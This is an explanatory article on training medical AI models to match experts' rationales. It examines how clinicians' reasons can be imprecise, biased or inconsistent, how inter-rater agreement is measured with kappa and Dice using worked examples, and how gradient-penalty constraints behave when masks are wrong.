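# What explanation-constrained models learn when experts' reasons are inconsistent or wrong

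## Labels, reasons and the ways a reason can be wrong

An explanation-constrained model is a machine-learning model that learns from experts' reasons as well as their answers. In ordinary training, a radiologist might mark several thousand scans "malignant" or "benign", and training adjusts the model until its answers mostly match hers. A rationale constraint also penalises the model when its reasons differ from the expert's. Researchers hope this will help models learn more from scarce data and stop them from reaching right answers for the wrong reasons. The method assumes that the experts' reasons are worth matching, but experts often disagree about their reasons and sometimes give wrong ones.

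### One nodule, one label, several reasons

Suppose a radiologist finds a nodule, a small rounded growth, on a CT scan of the lungs. She calls it malignant, outlines it and notes that its edge is spiculated, meaning that fine spikes run from it into the surrounding tissue. "Malignant" is the label, the answer a model learns to give. The outline and the note about spikes are the rationale, her reason for the label.

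Much research on lung nodules starts from records very like hers. The Cancer Imaging Archive hosts LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 CT cases. Four experienced thoracic radiologists marked each case independently, then reviewed it again with the other three readers' anonymous marks, without having to agree. For nodules of 3 mm or more, they drew outlines, rated eight characteristics such as spiculation, lobulation (a lobed contour) and texture, and scored the likelihood of malignancy from 1 to 5. *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* points out that these scores are radiological assessments, not pathologically confirmed diagnoses. The archive has a diagnosis from biopsy, surgery or follow-up for only a limited set of cases. So for most nodules the label and the rationale come from the same person at the same sitting, and an error in one may well have affected the other.

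The outline is also an incomplete reason. It shows a model where the nodule is, but a benign nodule would get an outline too. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues more generally that evidence alone is not an explanation, because it does not show how the evidence leads to the label.

Later sections deal with four forms of rationale. Experts can draw regions on an image, which researchers usually store as a mask that records which pixels count as relevant. They can name findings, such as "spiculated" (spiky-edged). In text, such as a radiology report, they can highlight the words that support the label, or they can write out their reasoning in sentences. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, note that highlights show only the importance of parts of the input. Written reasoning can bring in outside knowledge,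 such as why a spiky edge suggests cancer, but it is harder to check and to turn into a training signal.

### Why labels are not enough

Several decision rules often fit the same labels. If every malignant scan in a training set came from one hospital and every benign scan from another, "look for a tumour" and "look for the first hospital's stamp" would fit the labels equally well. The stamp is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

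In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a milder version of this in real data. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays and labels, with no rationales, from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. Sorting the films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The network trained on films from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those hospitals, but 0.815 on films from Indiana.

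Zech and colleagues resampled the data to check that the hospitals were the cause. When pneumonia rates were equal at both sites, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on familiar hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two sites, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

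Treatment also leaves traces on X-rays. Doctors insert chest drains to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, so a visible drain usually means that someone has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model relied on pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays.

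An outline around the diseased tissue is meant to rule out such cues, but it may not be enough. In the pneumonia study, the network could identify the hospital with near certainty from any one of about 73% of image regions, on average. A mask that kept its attention on the lungs would therefore stop it from using the metal token, but might not stop it from identifying the hospital.

The other motive is data efficiency. Hartmann and Sonntag cite results in which models learned more from the same number of examples when reasons came with the labels, but also a project in which highlighting took annotators twice as long as labelling alone. For lung nodules, it is still doubtful whether the extra effort is worthwhile. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning* (2026) compared a model that learned radiologists' findings alongside malignancy with one that learned malignancy alone, and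 found no clear and consistent gain. Shortcomings in the finding annotations may partly explain this.

### Five ways for a reason to fail

Explaining an answer is harder than giving one. Tan takes an example from psychology: most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. So an expert who labels very well may still give poor rationales, and rationales can be poor in at least five ways.

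A rationale is imprecise when it marks the right thing but loosely. According to *Automatic weighing attribute to retrieve similar lung cancer nodules*, the LIDC-IDRI readers drew each outline as an outer border that should not overlap the nodule. Filling in that outline, line included, therefore gives a mask slightly too large on every side. On a nodule 6 mm across, about typical for the collection, one extra pixel all round makes up a fair share of the mask's area.

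An incomplete rationale leaves out something that matters. Sometimes this is plain oversight: in two LIDC-IDRI files a reader recorded a nodule and forgot to rate its characteristics. More often it is how people explain things. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) notes that human explanations tend to name only a subset of the causes. Nodule size shows how costly this could be. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, predicted malignancy from estimates of the eight LIDC-IDRI characteristics plus nodule size. On patients from a different hospital their two models reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73, and size by itself reached 0.73. Size is not one of the eight characteristics. A radiologist could rate all eight with perfect care and still omit the most useful predictor. (The models recovered the ratings only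 roughly, so this does not prove the characteristics worthless.)

Irrelevant rationales are true but are not valid reasons for the label. If a reader marks a chest drain as evidence of pneumothorax, the drain is present in the image, but only because of an earlier diagnosis. A model trained to follow this rationale would learn the shortcut that the rationale was meant to prevent.

A rationale is false if it cites something that is absent or misread. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004), in *Limiting the playing field*, taught students ten diagnoses that can be made from an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The students then listed the features they saw on new traces, each shown with a suggested diagnosis that was sometimes wrong. The suggestion strongly influenced which features they reported. The students were beginners, so the size of the effect is weak evidence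 of how much specialists would be influenced.

The fifth fault, and the hardest to see, is that a reason given after the fact may be accurate and relevant but not be what moved the expert. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992) reports signs of this among leading radiologists. Four of them read chest films of young children for bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, and marked which of five supporting findings they saw. Each ambiguous film came with an invented history. Some readers were told the child had fever, cough and fast breathing, and the others were told it was a routine check on a well child. On ambiguous films of healthy children, the experts reported the average finding 28% of the time with the worrying history and 14% with the reassuring one. On ambiguous films of sick children,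 the history made almost no difference (32% and 34%). The overall effect was about half a finding per film, and it became marginal when the analysis left out findings that readers had called equivocal. Still, the diagnosis the experts already suspected evidently determined, at least in part, which findings they reported, so the checklist was not a set of independent observations.

Drawn regions can have the same problem. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 breast specialists mammograms for half a second each. The specialists distinguished normal mammograms from those of women who later developed cancer slightly better than chance (a median AUC of about 0.555), although the cancer was not yet visible. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists who saw images for half a second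 detected abnormalities above chance but could not say where they were. Normal reading takes far longer, and most outlines probably do surround something the reader used. But an expert can have a sound suspicion that she cannot tie to a location, and an annotation tool will still prompt her to mark one.

Any of these faults can accompany a correct label. A radiologist may correctly diagnose bronchiolitis because the child has a fever and a cough, then tick "bronchial wall thickening" on an X-ray that does not show it. Checking her label against the discharge diagnosis would not reveal the error. Removing cases with wrong labels from the training data therefore leaves in the cases where the label is right but the reason is wrong.

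### Slips, biases, habits and honest differences

A fault's effect on a model depends on how the fault recurs. Random errors have no consistent direction, as when an outline strays left on one scan and right on the next. They give the model no stable pattern to copy, so over enough cases they should mostly cancel out, although they weaken the signal. LIDC-IDRI contains an obvious slip, a rating of 5 on a scale for internal structure that has no fifth category.

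However, random errors within one rationale need not be independent. Norman and colleagues had three experts read 50 films twice, a week apart, without the patients' histories. In half of the paired readings, the expert changed the call on at least three of the five findings, and the changes tended to be all towards disease or all towards health. Five wrong findings on one film may therefore come from a single wavering impression, and a model that treats them as five independent pieces of evidence will give them too much weight.

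Systematic error recurs in the same direction, whether in one expert or a whole group. More data does not help, because each new case repeats the mistake and reinforces it in the model. For roughly 100 of the first 399 LIDC-IDRI cases, the five participating sites used inconsistent scales for spiculation and lobulation. This would be a consistent bias within a site but could look like random error in the pooled data. Until March 2010, the documentation also gave the wrong order for the values on these two scales. A developer who relied on it could have taught a model that smooth nodules were spiky, even though the individual ratings were sound.

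An idiosyncrasy is a stable habit of one expert that others do not share, whether or not it is a mistake. For example, some readers draw looser outlines than others. Zech and colleagues mention that radiologists may differ in how readily they include a possible diagnosis in a report. If one person supplies all the rationales, a model cannot separate that person's habits from medical knowledge. Each habit should have less influence when there are many annotators, unless something in the image, such as signs of which hospital's scanner was used, reveals who annotated it. These habits are hard to study in LIDC-IDRI because its files do not identify the same reader across cases.

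Some disagreement involves no error. One radiologist may cite a nodule's spiky margin and another its mixed texture, when both features are present and relevant. Forcing a single answer discards a good reason, and averaging the two may produce a reason that neither radiologist holds. Instructions can also create such differences. Tan compares a project that asked annotators for the most important words in a film review with one that asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. Careful annotators would highlight different words under each instruction. Norman and colleagues defend part of the influence they measured. They argue that a heart that looks enlarged may be normal in a child who lay at an angle, and that an expert should use context to decide. It is difficult to say how much of the disagreement between clinicians is harmless in this way, and the usual agreement statistics do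 not separate it from error.

### Reasons that look right and reasons that do the work

Models also generate reasons for their outputs, and a rationale constraint acts on those reasons. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the formal distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg.

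An explanation can be faithful to what a model used and still look wrong to an expert. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this background is entirely faithful, though it looks absurd next to a tumour outline. An explanation can also look plausible without being faithful, which is more dangerous because it alarms nobody. In one example from *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a language model cited five findings for a clinical case, but two of them, "congenital dysmorphic features" and "maternal substance use", had no effect on its answer. Across the study, anatomical terms were the most likely to affect the answer, but only 31.8% of them did.

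For image models, the model's reason is usually represented by a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes systems in which a person sees from the map that the model relies on a shortcut, such as a watermark, and corrects it. Many rationale constraints automate that correction by training the model to bring its map closer to the expert's mask. If the map misses part of what drives the model, training can make the map match the mask while the model still relies on the shortcut. The model's explanation then becomes more plausible but no more faithful.

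Researchers can test for faithfulness by intervening. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a method for medical questions that deletes a model's reasoning steps one at a time and counts a step as causal only if the answer changes. Interventions on image models show that where a model looks can differ greatly from what it uses. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component of an image model that concentrated on the text in the corner of chest X-rays in 62% of 200 images. When they disabled the matching component in a model trained for diagnosis, only 5% of predictions changed, and images with the corner-text pattern were affected no more than the rest. They conclude that other components carry the same information. Their results fit equally well with the diagnosis having hardly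 depended on the text in the first place, and a map of where the model looked cannot show which explanation is right.

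## How much clinical experts agree, and how agreement is measured

A rationale constraint encourages a model to rely on an expert's reason. If experts would give different reasons, what the model learns depends on whom the developers asked. Researchers measure agreement mainly with kappa statistics for categorical judgments, such as "malignant" or "spiculated", and with the Dice score for drawn regions. Most clinical studies measure agreement on labels or the location of lesions, and few measure agreement on experts' reasons.

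### Agreement beyond chance

Two readers who tossed coins would agree on about half their cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two readers exceed the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

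Suppose two radiologists each read the same 1,000 scans for a disease that half the patients have. Each recognises 90% of the sick patients and clears 90% of the healthy ones, and their errors are independent. On average their answers would look like this:

| | Reader B: disease | Reader B: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: disease | 410 | 90 | 500 |
| Reader A: no disease | 90 | 410 | 500 |

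Two readers agree on 820 of 1,000 scans, so observed agreement is 0.82. Each reader answers "disease" half the time. By chance they would both say "disease" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the scans and both say "no disease" on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

Now give the same two readers 1,000 scans from a population in which only 2% of people have the disease:

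| | Reader B: disease | Reader B: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: disease | 26 | 90 | 116 |
| Reader A: no disease | 90 | 794 | 884 |

The readers are as skilled as before, and their observed agreement is still 0.82. But because both nearly always answer "no disease", the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.116² + 0.884², or about 0.795, and kappa falls to 0.12.

The low figure does give some information, because when one reader reports the disease, the other confirms it only 26 times in 116. But kappas from a screening clinic and a cancer ward are not comparable measures of skill. Kappas for different named findings aren't either, since a rare finding tends to have a lower kappa than a common one that experts recognise equally well.

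Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of positive answers, so it shrinks when one answer dominates. AC1 is 0.77 for the second table, so one paper could report agreement of 0.12 and another 0.77 for the same readings.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two readers. For each case, it calculates the share of reader pairs that agree. If three of four readers call a nodule spiculated, three of the six possible pairs agree, and the case scores 0.5. The statistic averages these scores over all cases and corrects for chance using the readers' pooled answers. The readers can differ from case to case, as long as every case has the same number of readings. A single group figure can hide a lone dissenter or two opposed camps, so it helps to check agreement between each pair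 as well. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used both kinds of kappa in their study of 11 intensive-care consultants.

Kappa values are more useful than the labels attached to them. Sylolypavan and colleagues use a scale on which a Cohen's kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 is "weak", but *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, calls the same range "good".

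### Agreement between outlines

The Dice score measures how much two masks overlap. It is twice the area they share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical masks score 1 and masks that do not overlap score 0.

Small lesions lose more from a small slip, because a larger share of their pixels lies at the edge. In the first 30 LIDC-IDRI scans a pixel was on average about 0.66 mm wide, so a 6 mm nodule is about 9 pixels across. Treating nodules as squares keeps the arithmetic simple. If two readers draw the same 9 × 9 square but one draws it a pixel to the left, the masks share 72 pixels and the Dice score is (2 × 72) / (81 + 81) = 0.89. If one reader instead draws the edge a pixel further out on every side, her mask covers 121 pixels, and the score is (2 × 81) / (81 + 121) = 0.80. The same slips have very different costs across the range of sizes that LIDC-IDRI readers outlined:

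| Nodule width | Pixels across | Dice, one pixel sideways | Dice, one pixel larger all round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 6 mm | 9 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 30 mm | 46 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

An overlap score of 0.80 could mean a trivial difference on a small nodule or a substantial one on a large tumour. A rationale constraint that rewards overlap would likewise penalise a model heavily for missing the edge of a small nodule by less than a millimetre.

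Dice also doesn't measure how far apart two outlines are, so a near miss and a mark in the wrong lung both score 0. Researchers can compare outlines only where both readers drew one, so the average Dice score can be high even when one reader left many lesions unmarked. For lung nodules, such lesions are a large share of the total.

### Four radiologists and the same scans

The LIDC-IDRI radiologists did not have to agree, so their two readings show how often they agreed. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* (Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues, 2007) analysed the first 30 scans. Five institutions supplied six scans each, and radiologists from the other four read each set. All the radiologists were senior chest specialists with at least 15 years' experience. They sorted lesions into nodules of 3 mm or more, smaller nodules, and other lesions of 3 mm or more. They outlined the larger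 nodules and marked the rest with a point.

In the first, blinded reading, each radiologist worked alone. Between them they marked 71 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four marked only 24 of these (34%). In the second, unblinded reading, they saw one another's marks and could add, delete or change their own. Between them they then marked 59 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, of which 27 (46%) were marked by all four radiologists, 3 by three, 12 by two and 17 by one. The mean kappa between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.25 to 0.39.

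The rise from 34% to 46% overstates the effect of the second reading. The number of unanimous nodules grew by only three. Most of the improvement came from a smaller total, because 12 lesions that only one radiologist had called larger nodules moved into other categories. Seeing colleagues' marks mainly removed lone opinions, and the study had no pathology results to check whether those opinions were wrong.

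The radiologists also added marks on 350 occasions. Armato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists had overlooked these lesions or had seen them and decided that they fitted none of the categories. For 29 lesions, the only radiologist who had marked the lesion withdrew the mark after seeing that nobody else had made one, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing the original.

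Agreement was no better in the full collection. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) reports that at least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, and all four marked 928 of them (34.7%). For each of the other 1,741, at least one experienced radiologist did not classify the lesion as a nodule of that size, even after having a chance to see the others' marks.

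These marks are labels for a model that detects nodules, but a model that predicts malignancy can use the outlines as a rationale. The experts' disagreement then affects the rationale, because on about two-thirds of the nodules at least one of the four experts would have supplied no region for the model to match. Developers have to choose between the nodules that all four experts marked (27 in the first 30 scans) and those that any of them marked (59).

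The definition of truth also changes how well other radiologists appear to perform. *Assessment of radiologist performance* built panels from different combinations of two or three out of four radiologists and treated each panel's marks as the truth. The number of true nodules ranged from 15 to 89. Other radiologists found, on average, between 51.0% and 83.2% of these nodules, depending on how the panels defined truth.

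### Biopsies, interviews and brain recordings

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, and doctors often treat their diagnosis as definitive. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested 115 practising pathologists from eight US states. Each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per biopsy. Three internationally recognised specialists set the reference standard by reading all 240 independently, then resolving their differences in meetings.

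The pathologists matched the reference standard in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. The published counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.66. The pathologists matched the standard on 96% of readings of invasive cancer, 87% of harmless tissue and 84% of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. They matched it on only 48% of readings of atypia, where cells look abnormal but do not amount to cancer. Their diagnosis was milder than the standard in 35% of atypia readings and more serious in 17%.

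Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS, so the 75.3% agreement rate does not apply to everyday practice. But the panel's specialists also had more trouble with atypia. Their initial diagnoses matched the panel's final diagnosis on 80% of atypia readings, compared with 97% for invasive cancer. The pathologists had some sense of where they might differ from the panel, since they matched its diagnosis on 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder.

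Psychiatrists diagnose from interviews and have no slide to re-examine. In the DSM-5 field trials, which tested draft criteria for the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (a category that includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. For a proposed new diagnosis, mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, the clinicians agreed no more often than expected by chance.

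Some of that disagreement may come from patients telling two interviewers different things. Agreement also varied by setting, with a kappa for borderline personality disorder of 0.75 at one centre and 0.34 at another. A single figure for "psychiatrists" or for a diagnosis can therefore be a poor guide to how much the annotators of a particular dataset agree.

Experts agree only modestly when they read the same electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts from 18 institutions to sort ten-second EEG segments into seizures, four other patterns or "other" (*Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*). Pairs of experts agreed 52% of the time (kappa 0.42), and individual experts agreed with the group's consensus 65% of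 the time (kappa 0.61).

Jing and colleagues also examined why the experts differed. Most of the variation fitted a single curve relating missed patterns to false alarms, with experts at different points along it. The experts seem to have been about equally good at telling the patterns apart, but some wanted more evidence than others before reporting one. A model trained on one cautious expert's judgments would probably learn to be cautious too.

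Agreement has also been measured for a rare condition, status epilepticus, which is a dangerously prolonged seizure or run of seizures. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), five to seven experts read each of 604 EEGs from a portable device. Some of the researchers work for the device's manufacturer. The five experts who read the whole set agreed on the main finding in each recording 70.5% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.67. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because they leave out recordings on which no finding won a majority.

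Agreement looked excellent on the narrower question of whether a recording showed status epilepticus, with at least 80% of the experts giving the same answer on 582 of the 604 recordings. But the shared answer was "yes" on only 2 of those 582. A majority vote of the whole group found 8 cases. When Alsherbini and colleagues instead took the majority vote within every possible trio of experts, the number of cases ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the trio. A developer who kept only the recordings with strong agreement would have almost no examples of status epilepticus.

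The same study shows that an expert's score is inflated when the consensus used to judge it includes the expert's own vote. One reviewer detected 75% of the status epilepticus cases when the full group's majority defined them, but 60% when the other reviewers alone decided what counted as a case.

EEG readers can agree much more closely on some tasks. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* (2026), two neurophysiologists classified 64 recordings with kappas from 0.87 to 1.00. The recordings came from only 16 patients, all of whom had the same type of epilepsy surgery, and both readers judged a short list of features. *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development* (2026) reported an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on quantities, of 0.98 for isolated discharges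 and about 0 for several rarer patterns in the same 34 recordings. The researchers attribute the low values to how seldom those patterns appeared.

### Agreeing on the answer and on the evidence

None of these figures measures whether experts who give the same diagnosis would also point to the same evidence. They are likely to agree less about evidence, because a rationale usually has more parts than a label. Suppose two radiologists rate eight findings for each nodule and agree on any one finding 80% of the time. If the findings were independent, the radiologists would agree on all eight for only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of nodules. Findings tend to be correlated, as Norman and colleagues saw in the chest films, so full agreement should be more common than that, but it would still be much rarer than agreement on a single finding.

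Direct evidence on this point is limited and mixed. *Interobserver and intermethod variability in data interpretation of breast strain elastography* measured agreement on a finding, a category and a decision for the same 70 breast lesions. The finding was an elasticity score, which grades how stiff the tissue looks on ultrasound. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, was 0.865 for this score. It was 0.784 for the BI-RADS category, the standard scale of suspicion for breast lesions. Ordinary kappa was 0.839 for the decision whether to take a biopsy.

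So the observers agreed on one piece of evidence, the elasticity score, at least as well as on the conclusion. When they combined the score with the ordinary ultrasound image, agreement on the BI-RADS category rose to 0.848, while agreement on biopsy fell slightly to 0.822. With 70 lesions, these differences could easily be noise. An elasticity score is also a single grade on a fixed scale, which should be easier to agree on than a free choice of which features matter.

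After the unblinded reading of the lung scans, the four radiologists had all marked the same 102 lesions but agreed on the category of only 82. A rationale constraint based on location would count the other 20 as agreement too, even though a larger nodule and a non-nodule have quite different implications for the patient.

Datasets often don't record how much experts disagreed about evidence. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three pathologists independently diagnosed 240 breast slides and marked the regions that supported each diagnosis. They then met to agree on both, which produced 428 consensus regions. A model trained only on those regions would receive the same signal whether the pathologists had initially marked the same cells or disagreed on every slide.

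### The same expert on another day

Experts also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who reread breast biopsies six months after diagnosing them. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of cases with atypia.

These rates are close to the rates at which Elmore's pathologists matched an outside panel (96%, 84% and 48%). If most disagreement about atypia came from stable personal habits, pathologists should agree with themselves far more often than with other people. The difference is small, which suggests that many of these diagnoses are borderline, and the same pathologist might decide them differently on another day. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different slides and study designs.

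The EEG results suggest that stable differences in caution between experts explain more of the disagreement there. Unlike day-to-day wavering, these differences would not average out over many cases from the same expert.

A model can match an expert more often than she matches herself. Suppose a pathologist would call a borderline slide atypia 70% of the time. Two of her readings would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always answered "atypia" would match her 70% of the time. With enough similar cases, a model can learn an expert's usual answer and avoid some of her inconsistency.

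An expert's reasons can also vary between readings of the same case, as Norman's study of repeat chest film readings showed. That study counted findings on a checklist. For regions and written reasons, researchers cannot distinguish a reader's habits from her slips if she reads each case only once, and repeat readings take as much expert time as new cases.

### Agreement is not correctness

Kappa and Dice compare experts with one another. Neither contains any information about the patient, so experts who share a mistake will score well.

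The two readers in the first table were each right on 90% of scans, but their kappa was only 0.64 because their errors were independent. If they had made exactly the same errors, perhaps because they had the same teacher, their kappa would have been 1, and each would still have been wrong on 100 of the 1,000 scans. Agreement on drawn reasons can also be high when the reasons are wrong. Two radiologists who both circled a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung could have a Dice score near 1.

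Two of the three specialists on Elmore's panel, reading alone, missed a tiny area of invasive cancer in a biopsy that was mostly DCIS. A majority vote at that point would have recorded the wrong diagnosis, and the panel confirmed the invasion only when it met. Elmore and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than those of the pathologists it was judging.

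The DSM-5 researchers make a similar point about diagnostic criteria. Clinicians could agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, but fever has many causes, so a diagnosis based on fever alone would group together patients with different illnesses. They add that a diagnosis cannot be valid unless clinicians can apply it consistently. Low agreement therefore casts doubt on a set of labels or reasons more strongly than high agreement supports it.

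Later events sometimes provide an independent check on labels. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* had 13 British and Irish specialists review ten breast biopsies that local groups had failed to agree on. In all ten cases, doctors had since removed more tissue and found no cancer or remaining atypia, and the woman's next annual mammogram was normal. Such follow-up can count against a diagnosis of cancer, but it cannot show which cells a pathologist should have relied on. Most rationales have no such outside test, so developers can usually check them only against other experts' opinions.

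## How training turns a reason into a constraint

Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make a score called the loss as small as possible. With labels alone, the loss measures how far the model's answers are from the expert's. A rationale constraint adds a term for how far the model's reasons are from the expert's rationale:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

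The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the rationales influence training. At λ = 0 they have no effect, and at a very high λ the model matches them more closely but gets more answers wrong. The formula doesn't account for whether a rationale is right, so a wrong mask gets the same weight as a correct one unless developers add some measure of trust.

Methods differ mainly in how they calculate the explanation loss. The studies below all tested rationale constraints, but software, not clinicians, produced most of their masks by locating a known shortcut, often one the researchers had added themselves.

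### A penalty on the gradient

Much of the later work builds on a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). It uses the input gradient, which measures how much a model's output would change if one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. An annotator supplies a mask with a 1 for each feature that should be irrelevant and a 0 for the rest. A radiologist's outline gives the reverse, so developers would put 0s inside it and 1s everywhere else. Then:

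explanation loss = sum over all cases and features of (mask × gradient)²

Where the mask is 0, the product is 0, so the model can use the feature without penalty. Where the mask is 1, the loss grows with the square of the gradient, so training makes the model less sensitive to that feature. Ross and colleagues also kept weight decay, a standard small penalty on large weights.

They decided against rewarding large gradients in relevant areas because a model should often have small gradients even for relevant features when a case is far from the decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since human masks may be imprecise.

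One test of the method used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a grey square added to a corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on labels alone scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network trained with masks marking the squares scored about 96% on the test images, matching its accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

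Developers usually choose a setting like λ by trying several values on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ until the two losses are about the same size. At much higher values of λ, their model did no better than guessing. Their recommendation does not account for how reliable the masks are.

If a mask marks a shortcut with a 0, the model can use that shortcut just as it could without the constraint. Marking a real sign of disease with a 1 is usually worse, because training then suppresses evidence the model needs.

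Another of their experiments shows how a misplaced 1 in a mask can reduce accuracy. They made tiny images in which two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether three pixels at the top all had different colours. Models trained normally consistently learned the corner rule. When masks marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the model needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. When masks marked the corners themselves as irrelevant, accuracy was lower until there was enough data to learn the other rule. An expert who dismisses a sound reason could reduce accuracy in a similar way, and a real dataset may have no second rule to learn.

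### Swapped masks in a model with two features

A small calculation shows how the damage grows. Suppose a model predicts a quantity y from two features, x1 and x2, both standardised to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first is the true cause, and y = x1 exactly. The second is a shortcut that has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The model is linear, so its prediction is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and training has to choose the weights w1 and w2. With squared error, the average prediction loss is:

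(1 − w1)² − 1.8(1 − w1)w2 + w2²

In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is simply its weight, and it is the same in every case. If masks mark x1 as irrelevant in a share p1 of cases and x2 in a share p2, the average gradient penalty is:

λ(p1·w1² + p2·w2²)

At the lowest total loss, the derivatives with respect to w1 and w2 are both zero, which gives two equations:

(1 + λp1)w1 + 0.9·w2 = 1

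0.9·w1 + (1 + λp2)w2 = 0.9

Their solution is:

w1 = (1 + λp2 − 0.81) / D

w2 = 0.9·λ·p1 / D

where D = (1 + λp1)(1 + λp2) − 0.81.

p1 multiplies the whole expression for w2, so the model gives weight to the shortcut only if some masks mark the true cause as irrelevant. The table uses λ = 1. A correct mask marks only the shortcut as irrelevant, and a swapped mask marks only the true cause. The last two columns give the average squared error when the shortcut keeps its correlation of 0.9 and when it has none.

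| Masks swapped | w1 | w2 | Error, shortcut intact | Error, shortcut broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 1.28 |

Training on labels alone would give weights of (1, 0) here, because x1 predicts y perfectly. The example therefore shows the harm done by errors in the masks but doesn't show the benefit of constraints.

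The harm is easy to miss during development. With every mask swapped, the error is only 0.13 on data like the training data, but it rises to 1.28 when the shortcut no longer holds. That is worse than ignoring both features and always predicting the average, which gives an error of 1.

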